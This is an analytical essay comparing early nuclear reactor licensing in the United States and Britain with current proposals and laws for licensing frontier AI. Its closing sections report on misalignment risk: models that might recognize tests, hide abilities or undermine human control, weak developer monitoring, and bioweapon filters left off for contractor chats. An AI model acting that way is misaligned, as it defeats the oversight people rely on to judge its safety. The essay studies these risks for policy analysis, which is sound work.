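Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer near Three Mile Island that researchers could attribute to the accident. The public still suffered. About 144,000 people left their homes, and experts feared for several days that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, until they established that the vessel contained too little oxygen.

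### Counting near misses

One severe accident in about 500 reactor-years is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The lowest rate in that range is close to the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a core melt.

Near misses provided more evidence. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports of faults at American plants between 1969 and 1979. They examined 529 in detail and identified 169 events that could have formed part of a serious accident, 52 of them significant. For each event, they estimated the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed, leading to severe core damage. Together, these estimates implied 1.7 to 4.5 such accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every three to eight years for 70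 reactors.

Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California contributed heavily to the result. Human error played a part in about 38 percent of the significant events.

The NRC later acknowledged that the estimate was controversial because it was so high. William Cottrell, who directed the center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory where the two engineers worked, warned that it might be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high. Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the estimate. The list of events is more useful than the estimate, because regulators could have compiled much of the list before 1979 and seen how often small faults and human mistakes were getting plants into trouble.

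### Why Congress broke up the AEC

By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC's double role to a fox guarding a henhouse. In October 1971, James Schlesinger, the agency's new chairman, told industry leaders not to expect it to fight their political and commercial battles. He wanted it to act as "a referee serving the public interest". But disputes over emergency cooling and radioactive waste continued, and opponents contested more and more licenses.

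Industry also had reasons to want a change. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing and, presumably, do it faster. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the AEC's other work. The split therefore served both people who thought licensing was too lax and those who thought it was too slow.

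The AEC's wish to promote reactors weakened its reviews in some cases. It approved Fermi before its advisers were satisfied, persuaded the ACRS not to send a critical letter in 1966, and put breeder development ahead of research on emergency cooling. But its staff also imposed many requirements that industry opposed, and Walker and Wellock credit it with twenty years of conscientious regulation. The AEC's double role as promoter and regulator seems to have done most damage to research and openness. It does not explain why reviewers neglected small leaks, because the NRC, which had no duty to promote reactors, neglected them too, and it was the NRC that licensed the second reactor at Three Mile Island to operate in 1978.

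### What the reviews cost

Utilities complained instead that review added years and expense without making plants much safer. One executive said the AEC's experts had "no serious economic discipline". The industry was already in trouble before Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they had canceled 53 orders by the end of 1978, by the Energy Information Administration's count.

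Safety review was only one possible cause. General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on the fixed-price plants they sold in the 1960s, so the early prices had been too low. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the oil embargo. Some of the delay came from environmental law. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the AEC was not taking seriously its duty to consider environmental effects, and utilities feared long waits for nearly finished plants.

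The evidence about safety gains is mixed. Minarick and Kukielka found no apparent difference in the number of significant events between large and small plants. Large plants were generally newer and had faced tougher reviews, so the extra requirements may have achieved little, or they may have offset new hazards that large plants posed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* points to improvement after the accident. Most kinds of fault became less frequent in 1980 and 1981, though some of the decreases could have been chance, and the overall estimate of severe core damage fell. These gains followed changes that regulators and companies made after the accident, so they do not show that the earlier reviews were worth their cost.

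Solomon and colleagues expected an accident to cost a utility $800 million. At 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, the average loss is $1.4 million to $3.6 million per reactor per year, so rules that halved the risk would save an owner $0.7 million to $1.8 million a year. Delaying a finished plant by six months would cost about $36 million, at their estimate of $200,000 a day for replacement electricity. That is as much as the owner would save in twenty to fifty years. On these figures, utilities had good reason to resent delay. But this rough calculation leaves out everyone outside the company, including the 144,000 people who fled Three Mile Island and anyone a failed containment would have harmed.

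## Which conditions made review before accidents possible

Six features of the American case could explain why review began before a major accident. Reactor technology was secret. The government owned all the fuel and had been the only operator of reactors, and its scientists had foreseen accidents. Companies wanted protection from liability, and the public feared radiation. By 1957 all six were present to some degree, so we cannot tell from the American case alone which of them mattered.

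Comparing cases can rule out some of these conditions. A condition was not necessary if review took place without it, and not sufficient if it was present and no review followed. But six conditions that may each be present or absent give 2^6 = 64 combinations, and only a few of those have occurred.

The order of events weakens two explanations for why review began: public fear of fallout and industry's liability problem. Review began before most Americans knew what fallout was, and the licensing law came three years before the indemnity law. The liability problem did help strengthen review in 1957, when Anderson attached his reforms to the indemnity bill that industry wanted.

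### Why X-ray machines needed no reactor license

In 1955 the AEC had to decide which machines its new rules would cover. The 1954 Act's test was whether a device could make or use enough special nuclear material to matter for national security or affect public health. Harold Price's staff left out X-ray machines, cyclotrons and other accelerators, which speed up charged particles for research or medicine.

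According to Mazuzan and Walker, the staff concluded that these machines posed no threat to national security, because the United States had no monopoly on the know-how for building and running them and they could produce only negligible amounts of special nuclear material. The staff also saw no overriding health reason for federal control, since trained people ran the machines in laboratories and clinics. The AEC had not licensed them under the 1946 Act either.

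The health argument is weaker. The first private reactor, at North Carolina State College, also had trained operators, and the AEC licensed both the reactor and the four people who ran it. X-rays were also a significant source of radiation. The National Academy of Sciences found in 1956 that Americans received much more radiation from X-rays than from fallout.

Comparing reactors with X-ray machines does not show that the AEC licensed reactors to control bomb material rather than to protect the public. Unlike an X-ray machine, a reactor contained material of military value and could contaminate a city, and the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more. The wording of the Act also pointed toward leaving X-ray machines out, because they contain no special nuclear material.

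By-product material is a better test of the two explanations. The AEC used this term for radioactive material, other than uranium, thorium and plutonium, that forms when people make or use nuclear fuel. Hospitals and laboratories needed an AEC license for it even under the 1946 Act, although most of it is useless for a bomb and a small medical source cannot endanger a city. Radium had killed workers who painted watch dials, but it fell outside the definition because it comes from ore.

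The AEC licensed by-product material but not radium or X-ray machines. A simple explanation is that by-product material came from the government's own reactors, so the government could set conditions when it handed the material over, while radium and X-ray machines were already in private hands. Neither military value nor known harm explains the difference.

The AEC's commissioners also decided that factories shaping fuel for reactors needed no facility license, because they would already need a license for the fuel. The staff exempted machines that could enrich uranium only to less than 10 percent uranium 235, so that the rules would not cover ordinary industrial centrifuges and distillation columns. These choices suggest that control of nuclear material strongly influenced who needed a license. They do less to explain why the AEC then examined the risk of reactor accidents so closely, since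 knowing where the fuel was would not have required a hazards summary report.

### Private fuel after 1964

For the first ten years, the owner of a private reactor needed two licenses from the AEC, one for the plant and one to possess the government's fuel, and applied for both together. The AEC then set aside enough fuel for the license period, which could be up to forty years. Even without a reactor licensing law, nobody could have run a power reactor unless the AEC agreed to supply the fuel.

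Congress gave up part of the government's control over nuclear material in the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which became law on 26 August 1964. *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (Johnson, 1966) explains that the act ended mandatory government ownership and changed how the AEC regulated and distributed the material.

Reactor reviews continued and became no easier. The ACRS held up two large plants in 1966 over the danger of a molten core, construction permits took longer to get, and the AEC adopted its general design criteria in 1971. The government could therefore keep reviewing reactors without owning the fuel.

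Reactor review continued after a 1964 law allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel, but this does not show that review could have started without government ownership. By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a trained staff, written rules and an advisory committee that Congress had made permanent, and companies were used to applying for permits. The government also kept its enrichment plants. The law let the AEC enrich uranium for customers under long-term contracts from 1969, so utilities still depended on it for a service they needed. The change therefore did not test whether review could continue without any government control over the fuel supply.

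The AEC looked for other ways to enforce its rules. An advisory panel reported in March 1967 on safeguarding special nuclear material. In January 1969 the agency asked Congress for power to fine companies that broke its regulations or their license conditions, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation-1969* (1969). The AEC had more need of such penalties once it no longer owned the material, though it might have wanted them anyway.

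By 1955, before it issued its first construction permits for private power plants, the AEC had declassified most of its literature on reactor technology. Its review of commercial reactors therefore did not depend on secrecy. Earlier secrecy had, however, helped keep companies out of the field until Congress could set the terms for their entry.

### Britain before Windscale

Britain is a useful comparison because its licensing law came after a serious accident. The Windscale fire broke out in October 1957, and Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act in 1959. However, the government had a good deal of control over reactors before the fire.

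Section 10 of Britain's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let a minister forbid anyone to build a nuclear plant or produce atomic energy without a license. In practice the government relied on its control of fuel. On 29 February 1956, nineteen months before the Windscale fire, a member of Parliament asked how ministers would control private companies. R. A. Butler replied for the government that administrative control was adequate because companies could get fuel only from the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that developed and ran reactors. Hansard (1956), the official record of Parliament, also reports him saying that ministers were considering whether industry's growing interest called for using their legal powers, and adding, "I am satisfied that we can do what we like."

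The Authority opened Calder Hall, a full-scale nuclear power station, that October. The publicly owned electricity boards then began building their own stations. In April 1958 another member asked what general directions the government had given the Central Electricity Generating Board to limit radioactive danger if one of its new plants broke down. "None, Sir," answered Sir Ian Horobin, a junior minister (Hansard, 1958). He said the reactors' designers had consulted closely with the Authority's safety staff and a formal code of practice was coming. The government also intended to license and inspect the reactors, as he had announced that February.

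British reactors got expert advice before Windscale, but the electricity boards could start building without a safety license, whereas an American company first needed a construction permit. Britain had a state fuel monopoly, a secret weapons program and experienced government scientists, but for more than ten years these did not lead to regular licensing. Butler cited the fuel monopoly as a reason why existing controls were enough.

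### Whether the fire caused the law

Two articles in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International disagree about the fire's effect. *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* says the fire led to the Act and to Britain's nuclear inspectorate. *UKAEA's first 50 years* says the proposal for an independent inspectorate predated the fire, and that the fire hastened the inspectorate's creation.

The timing supports a link between the fire and the plan for licensing and inspection. Horobin announced the plan on 10 February 1958, four months after the fire, in reply to a question about protecting the public from contamination.

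Ministers' actions and statements also point to other causes. When Prime Minister Harold Macmillan reported on the accident in November 1957, he told Parliament that it had "no bearing on the safety of the nuclear power stations" under construction. He announced three committees under the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck, but no licensing law (Hansard, 1957). The bill that followed exempted the Authority, which ran Windscale, so the reactor that burned would not have needed a license.

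Lord Mills, the minister of power, defended the Authority's exemption in Parliament (Hansard, 1958). He said that the Authority's work was mostly experimental and that inspectors would have needed to be as expert as its scientists. The government planned instead to direct the Authority to follow the licensing department's safety codes as far as practicable. The exemption lasted until the 1990s.

Mills said the government tried to look ahead and not "wait until events overtook us". The embarrassing fire gave him an obvious reason to say so, but Britain did have six nuclear power stations under construction or planned, and one private research reactor had just started up. Butler's answer also shows that ministers were reconsidering their controls before the fire, although he mentioned only existing powers and not a new inspectorate. The fire most likely sped up a change that the spread of reactors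 beyond the Authority would have brought anyway, though this can't be tested.

Liability was another motive for the bill. It made owners pay for radiation damage even if they were not negligent, but capped the amount at £5 million per accident unless Parliament decided otherwise. That was about $14 million at the time, a fortieth of the American limit but more than fifty times the claims from Windscale. Lord Wilmot, an opposition peer, argued that existing powers were enough to license reactors and asked whether the bill was meant "merely" to let private users escape their financial liabilities. Mills denied this in Hansard (1958), but he had told the Lords a few weeks earlier that businesses could not be expected to operate with unlimited liability.

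Reginald Maudling, who introduced the bill in the Commons, also gave a safety reason for it. He said the existing licensing power was theoretical and could not give regular assurance that owners met the highest standards (Hansard, 1959). The Act came into force on 1 April 1960, before any British commercial plant had had a major accident. Britain is therefore a second case of early licensing, although its licensing also followed an accident.

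### Handing reactors to new owners

In both countries, regular licensing began when the government let other organizations own power reactors. While a single state body built and ran the reactors, officials could rely on its managers and advisers. Once a utility was in charge, officials needed a formal way to set conditions and check that the owner met them. This explanation fits the evidence better than secrecy or fuel ownership alone, and also explains why both governments exempted many of their own reactors.

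Government experience made the reviews possible in practice. Price's hazards reports grew out of the AEC's reviews of its own reactors. Macmillan told Parliament that practically all of Britain's real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. But neither country tried to license reactors without government experts, so comparing the two cannot show how well that would have worked.

Two countries are also a small sample, and they were not independent. They were allies with similar weapons programs, and British ministers discussed the issue with other governments before setting their liability limit. A third country with private reactors from the start would be a better test of whether the handover mattered.

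### A law to promote reactors

A sceptic could argue that the 1954 Act is a poor example of foresight because it was meant mainly to promote nuclear power and regulated it only lightly. The policy behind the Act supports this view. In March 1953 the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on defense and foreign affairs, made competitive nuclear power a national goal. Holl and colleagues report that the Council expected state authorities to "assume increasing responsibility for safety aspects of reactor operation".

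Congress then debated the bill for more than six months, mainly over public versus private power, and the debate included one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history. Democrats feared that the government would give away technology the public had paid for. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, lists "liberal licensing provisions" among the conditions that allowed private nuclear power to develop. In February 1955 Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, said the new rules aimed "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible".

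The sceptic is largely right about why Congress acted in 1954. But Congress made the AEC, rather than the states, responsible for protecting public safety, and in at least one respect it demanded more than the agency wanted. In April 1955 Lewis Strauss suggested asking the Joint Committee to drop the requirement to license reactor operators, which industry also opposed. Price talked him out of it, partly because the committee had already rejected the AEC's arguments.

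A promotional purpose also does not explain why the ACRS objected to Piqua's site or why the AEC's staff turned down Jamestown's. Those judgments came from experts who had been looking for possible accidents in government reactors since 1947, and the Act gave the AEC enough authority to apply their advice to private reactors.

Promotion may even have made licensing easier to accept. The 1946 Act had barred companies from owning power reactors, so even a conditional license gave them a right they had never had. A federal license for X-ray machines would have restricted doctors and hospitals that were already using them freely. That would have made it much harder to include X-ray machines, though Price's staff did not give this as a reason for leaving them out.

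## Whether governments have comparable control over AI

A government can control a technology by forbidding people to use it without permission, or by controlling something they need in order to use it. In 1954 the United States controlled reactors in both ways. Companies could not own one until Congress changed the law, and the Atomic Energy Commission held the fuel, the secrets and nearly all the operating experience. By contrast, private firms developed AI, researchers published much of the early work, and more than a billion people already use the products. An AI license would therefore restrict something companies already do, rather than give them a new right as a reactor license did.

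### Proposals to license AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI systems above a certain level of capability. That month he and two colleagues also proposed an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

The enthusiasm did not last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government came to worry more about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI systems. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar companies from deploying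 advanced models unless they took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's laboratories. The bill did not become law.

A year later OpenAI was again asking for binding rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. The company's opinion is weak evidence about whether licensing would work, because it has reversed its position more than once and because a large developer can afford tests that a smaller rival cannot.

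### What researchers took from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use nuclear precedents to draw lessons for AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then followed up references. Each work had to engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. Requiring recommendations probably tilted the sample toward people who found the comparison useful, because it excluded anyone who examined the analogy and recommended nothing.

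Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas:

- The early development of a transformative technology, including scientists' attempts to control the atomic bomb before it existed.
- International security and strategy, such as deterrence and races between rival powers.
- International institutions and agreements, where many authors discuss an "IAEA for AI" and most stress its limits.
- Domestic safety regulation, which draws on nuclear power and also on aviation, medicines and finance.

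The work on domestic regulation is the newest, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic. It calls for an outside regulator with deep technical knowledge, monitoring from development through deployment, and systems for reporting accidents and near misses. Some proposals would let private auditors check a company's management and security while public bodies tested the most dangerous capabilities. Another, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance.

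Hatz calls affirmative safety a cornerstone of *modern* nuclear regulation, but the AEC licensed Yankee without any such limits. Much of this literature borrows from a regulatory system with decades of operating experience, whereas an AI regulator would start closer to Harold Price's position in 1955.

Hatz concludes only that the analogy can supply concepts, identify approaches that failed and make bold proposals easier to discuss, even where the two technologies differ. That is a good reason to study the nuclear case, but it does not show that governments could license AI in the same way. Hatz lists private industry's dominant role among the main differences.

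### Chips and nuclear fuel

The nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium is the advanced computer chip. Developers need thousands of them to train a large model, and California's frontier AI law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold does much the same job as the hundred grams of nuclear material in the AEC's Part 50. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and works at 40 percent of capacity. Training a model at the threshold then takes

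10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 40 megawatts, two-thirds of the electricity Shippingport was built to deliver. A company would struggle to hide such a data center. Officials may have to approve the building and its power supply, but no American agency has to approve the model that a company trains inside.

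Several of the proposals Hatz reviewed would control AI through chips, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. One plan, "Chips for Peace", would have participating countries regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and deny key inputs to countries that stayed out. Hatz also reports two limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who obtains it can copy.

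The second, more serious limit is that control over chips is strongest before and during training and much weaker once the weights have spread. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did. The AEC's hold over a reactor owner, by contrast, lasted because the owner needed new fuel for as long as the plant ran.

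The government has never owned the chips used to train AI models. Since October 2022 it has used export controls to keep the most advanced ones from China, but an American company needs no federal permission to buy them and train a model in the United States. The export controls therefore don't give the Commerce Department the kind of power over American developers that the Atomic Energy Commission had over utilities.

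The controls are hard to enforce even at the border. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in early December where members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Price argued that companies would guard nuclear fuel because it was valuable. That argument is even weaker for chips, because a manufacturer is paid for each chip it sells, wherever the chip ends up.

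### Secrets, experience and testing agreements

In 1954 an engineer needed a security clearance to read much of the work on power reactors. In 2017 researchers at Google openly published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The leading AI companies have since become secretive about their methods and weights, but these secrets belong to the companies, and a government usually has to ask to examine them.

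Secrecy may not last long in any case. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviewed, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, so rivals would not be far behind.

Governments have gained some access to AI models through agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test major new models before and after release. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements let its staff look for dangers and suggest fixes, but not stop a release.

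The AEC could compare a company's reactor with ones it had built and run itself, but no government agency has trained a frontier model. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in June 2026 that the Trump administration had started restricting models with "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS, citing Politico. Khan served the other party, but he has identified a real difference from the AEC. Price's hazards group also began small, but it could call on the ACRS and the government's laboratories. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies a regulator would have to judge.

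### What the law requires before release

As of early December 2026, these are the main rules a developer faces before releasing a frontier model:

| Government | What the developer must do | Can officials refuse release in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nothing under any general AI law; a voluntary program offers government testing | No licensing power, though officials have used export controls to restrict models |
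| California | Publish a safety framework and, by the time of release, a report on the model | No |
| European Union | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks | No, but the Commission can act to restrict or withdraw a model |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register before offering many public services | Yes, in practice |

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

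California came closer to restricting the release of AI models in 2024. Its legislature passed a bill that would have required safeguards and outside audits, banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

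The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Unlike a company building a reactor, the developer does not need a permit. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. The act also lets it seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall, much as a regulator can recall a faulty car.

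China's system looks most like licensing. Under rules from 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice it waits for the regulator to register the service, so the government can refuse a launch. However, the assessment deals largely with illegal and politically unwelcome content, and the government has not used its power mainly to prevent the kind of catastrophe the AEC's reviewers worried about. The rules also do not cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China.

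### Control without a licensing law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on these models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

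Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that the controls forced both models out of public access. Both accounts may be right, because an online service cannot easily tell which users are foreign and may have to block everyone to comply with such a ban.

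On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested the limit. Altman called it "bad news". According to the think tank, the administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The center, which opposes the administration on much else, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The events support its main point, since OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in a narrow sense after it had just seen the government restrict a competitor's product.

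This was real control, but it lacked much of what made the AEC's reviews work. Price's staff published its draft rules before the AEC approved any private power plant. The White House finalized its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so those two sources are not independent, but CBS reported the same secrecy. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers or what a developer must show.

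The framework also has gaps. The executive order concentrates on hacking, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports an exemption for cheaper models whose developers share them openly. Hashim and colleagues report that, more recently, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

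### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have started to propose formal powers. In July a bipartisan group introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

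Hashim and colleagues compare three more recent bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation program and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, tests before internal or public use, and power to block release |
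| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, approval would come at about the point where a reactor owner needed an operating license. But Yankee's owner needed that license before loading any fuel, while an AI company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would cover this internal use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them. This power is closer to a construction permit, because officials could step in before the product exists.

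Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers very long at the current pace of progress. Congress has passed none of these bills.

### How far the analogy holds

The first argument for treating frontier AI like reactors is that few companies develop it. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the three American companies with a clear lead, and the reactor industry of 1955 was about as small. Training a leading model also takes a large, conspicuous facility. The developers acknowledge that their products could cause a catastrophe, as General Electric did with reactors. The government delayed GPT-5.6 with little more than a request, so it can influence the leading companies without owning anything they need.

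Critics of the analogy argue that reactor reviewers could concentrate on one main danger, the release of fission products. The same AI model can write software, give medical advice or help a hacker, so its reviewers have to consider what millions of users might do with it. A model is also harder to confine. The AEC could require an empty zone around the Dresden reactor because it stayed in one place, but a model can run in many data centers at once and serve people anywhere. If a developer publishes the weights, the government cannot later retrieve every copy.

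These objections count more against controlling how people use AI than against reviewing a new model while one company still holds the only copy. A government also does not have to own a product's ingredients to license it. The United States approves medicines that private companies invent and make, and it kept reviewing reactors after its monopoly on nuclear fuel ended. But it lacks a law for AI that sets out who must apply, what they must show and who can refuse them.

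Such a law would still not cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and the best models with published weights are only some months behind the leading models. Refusing to license an American model might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by those months, but it could not prevent the spread unless other governments also restricted their developers.

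## What can be known in advance about AI accidents

Even with a licensing law for AI, officials would have to judge catastrophes that nobody had yet seen, as the AEC's reviewers did in 1955. Some version of each kind of evidence those reviewers used exists for AI, but it differs in quality.

### Estimates of harm

No AI study does quite what WASH-740 did, which was to start with a known stock of radioactivity and follow it to the people downwind. The nearest attempts concern hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates the danger into distinct kinds of attack and estimates the yearly cost of each. In outline,

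expected damage = *A* × *n* × *p* × *H*

where *A* is the number of groups that would try the attack, *n* is how often each one tries in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the damage from a success. The researchers first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how much a model with given test results would change them.

To use invented numbers, suppose 200 groups each launch five attacks a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success does $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If AI doubled the success rate and attracted another 100 groups, the expected damage would rise to $600 million a year.

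This method has one advantage over WASH-740, because ordinary hacking already causes losses that researchers can count. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method in full, points out that a forecast of a tenfold increase can turn out to be wrong. If yearly losses don't rise, researchers can look for the mistake. The Brookhaven team couldn't check its estimates this way. But the check works only for harms that happen often. Errors in the method's four factors also multiply, so if each factor could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 81 times too high or too low. The highest possible result would then be about 6,500 times the lowest, not far from the factor of 10,000 that separated the experts' odds in 1957.

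For a rare catastrophe, AI also lacks the one quantity the Brookhaven team could calculate well, the amount of fission products in a reactor. Physicists could work this out from the reactor's power and running time. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, but no physical law connects that number to what a model can do. A model's abilities also depend on later training, the software it can use and the user's skill. Testers can prove that a model is able to do something, but if it fails, the reason may be a poor prompt rather than a lack of ability.

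The spread of radioactivity has no good equivalent in AI either. Fission products thin out and decay as they travel, whereas a copied model works as well as the original. The damage depends on what people choose to do with it and how well others defend themselves.

Estimates are weakest for loss of control, in which AI systems act against the people meant to be in charge of them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on a test only because training taught it to do well on that test. McCullough's 1957 list of missing data was also long, but engineers knew which experiments to run to learn how steel behaves under radiation.

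### A trial with beginners

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the fear that AI could help untrained people do dangerous biology. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic code, and randomly assigned who could use AI models from mid-2025 and who had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

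The trial is only mildly reassuring about those models. It recorded nine successes in all, so it would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers' later analysis estimated that the effect of AI on a typical task was between a 26 percent drop in success and a 2.6-fold rise.

The result also became outdated quickly. Developers had already released more capable models by the time this trial was published in February 2026, whereas BORAX-I's findings about steam still applied to water-cooled reactors built years later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since mentioned "concerning results" from biology trials in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He was defending the company's safety record, so the remark is weaker evidence than a published trial.

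### The developer's own account

Anthropic's nearest equivalent of a hazards summary report is its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, bases its argument on eight claims. Three of these are that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's staff have thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report also lists reasons the argument might be mistaken. For example, dangerous traits might appear suddenly in larger models, or models might recognize tests more often than the staff believe.

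Yankee's engineers used the same kind of reasoning, but they stated their margins in degrees and heat units, which a reviewer could recalculate. Anthropic states its rating of misalignment risk in words, and raised it from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider can dispute the change but has no formula for checking it.

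A safety argument can be sound on paper and still fail because somebody left a safeguard off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. SL-1 had a similar gap between the reactor that experts reviewed and the one its crew was running two years later.

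### METR and the ACRS

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

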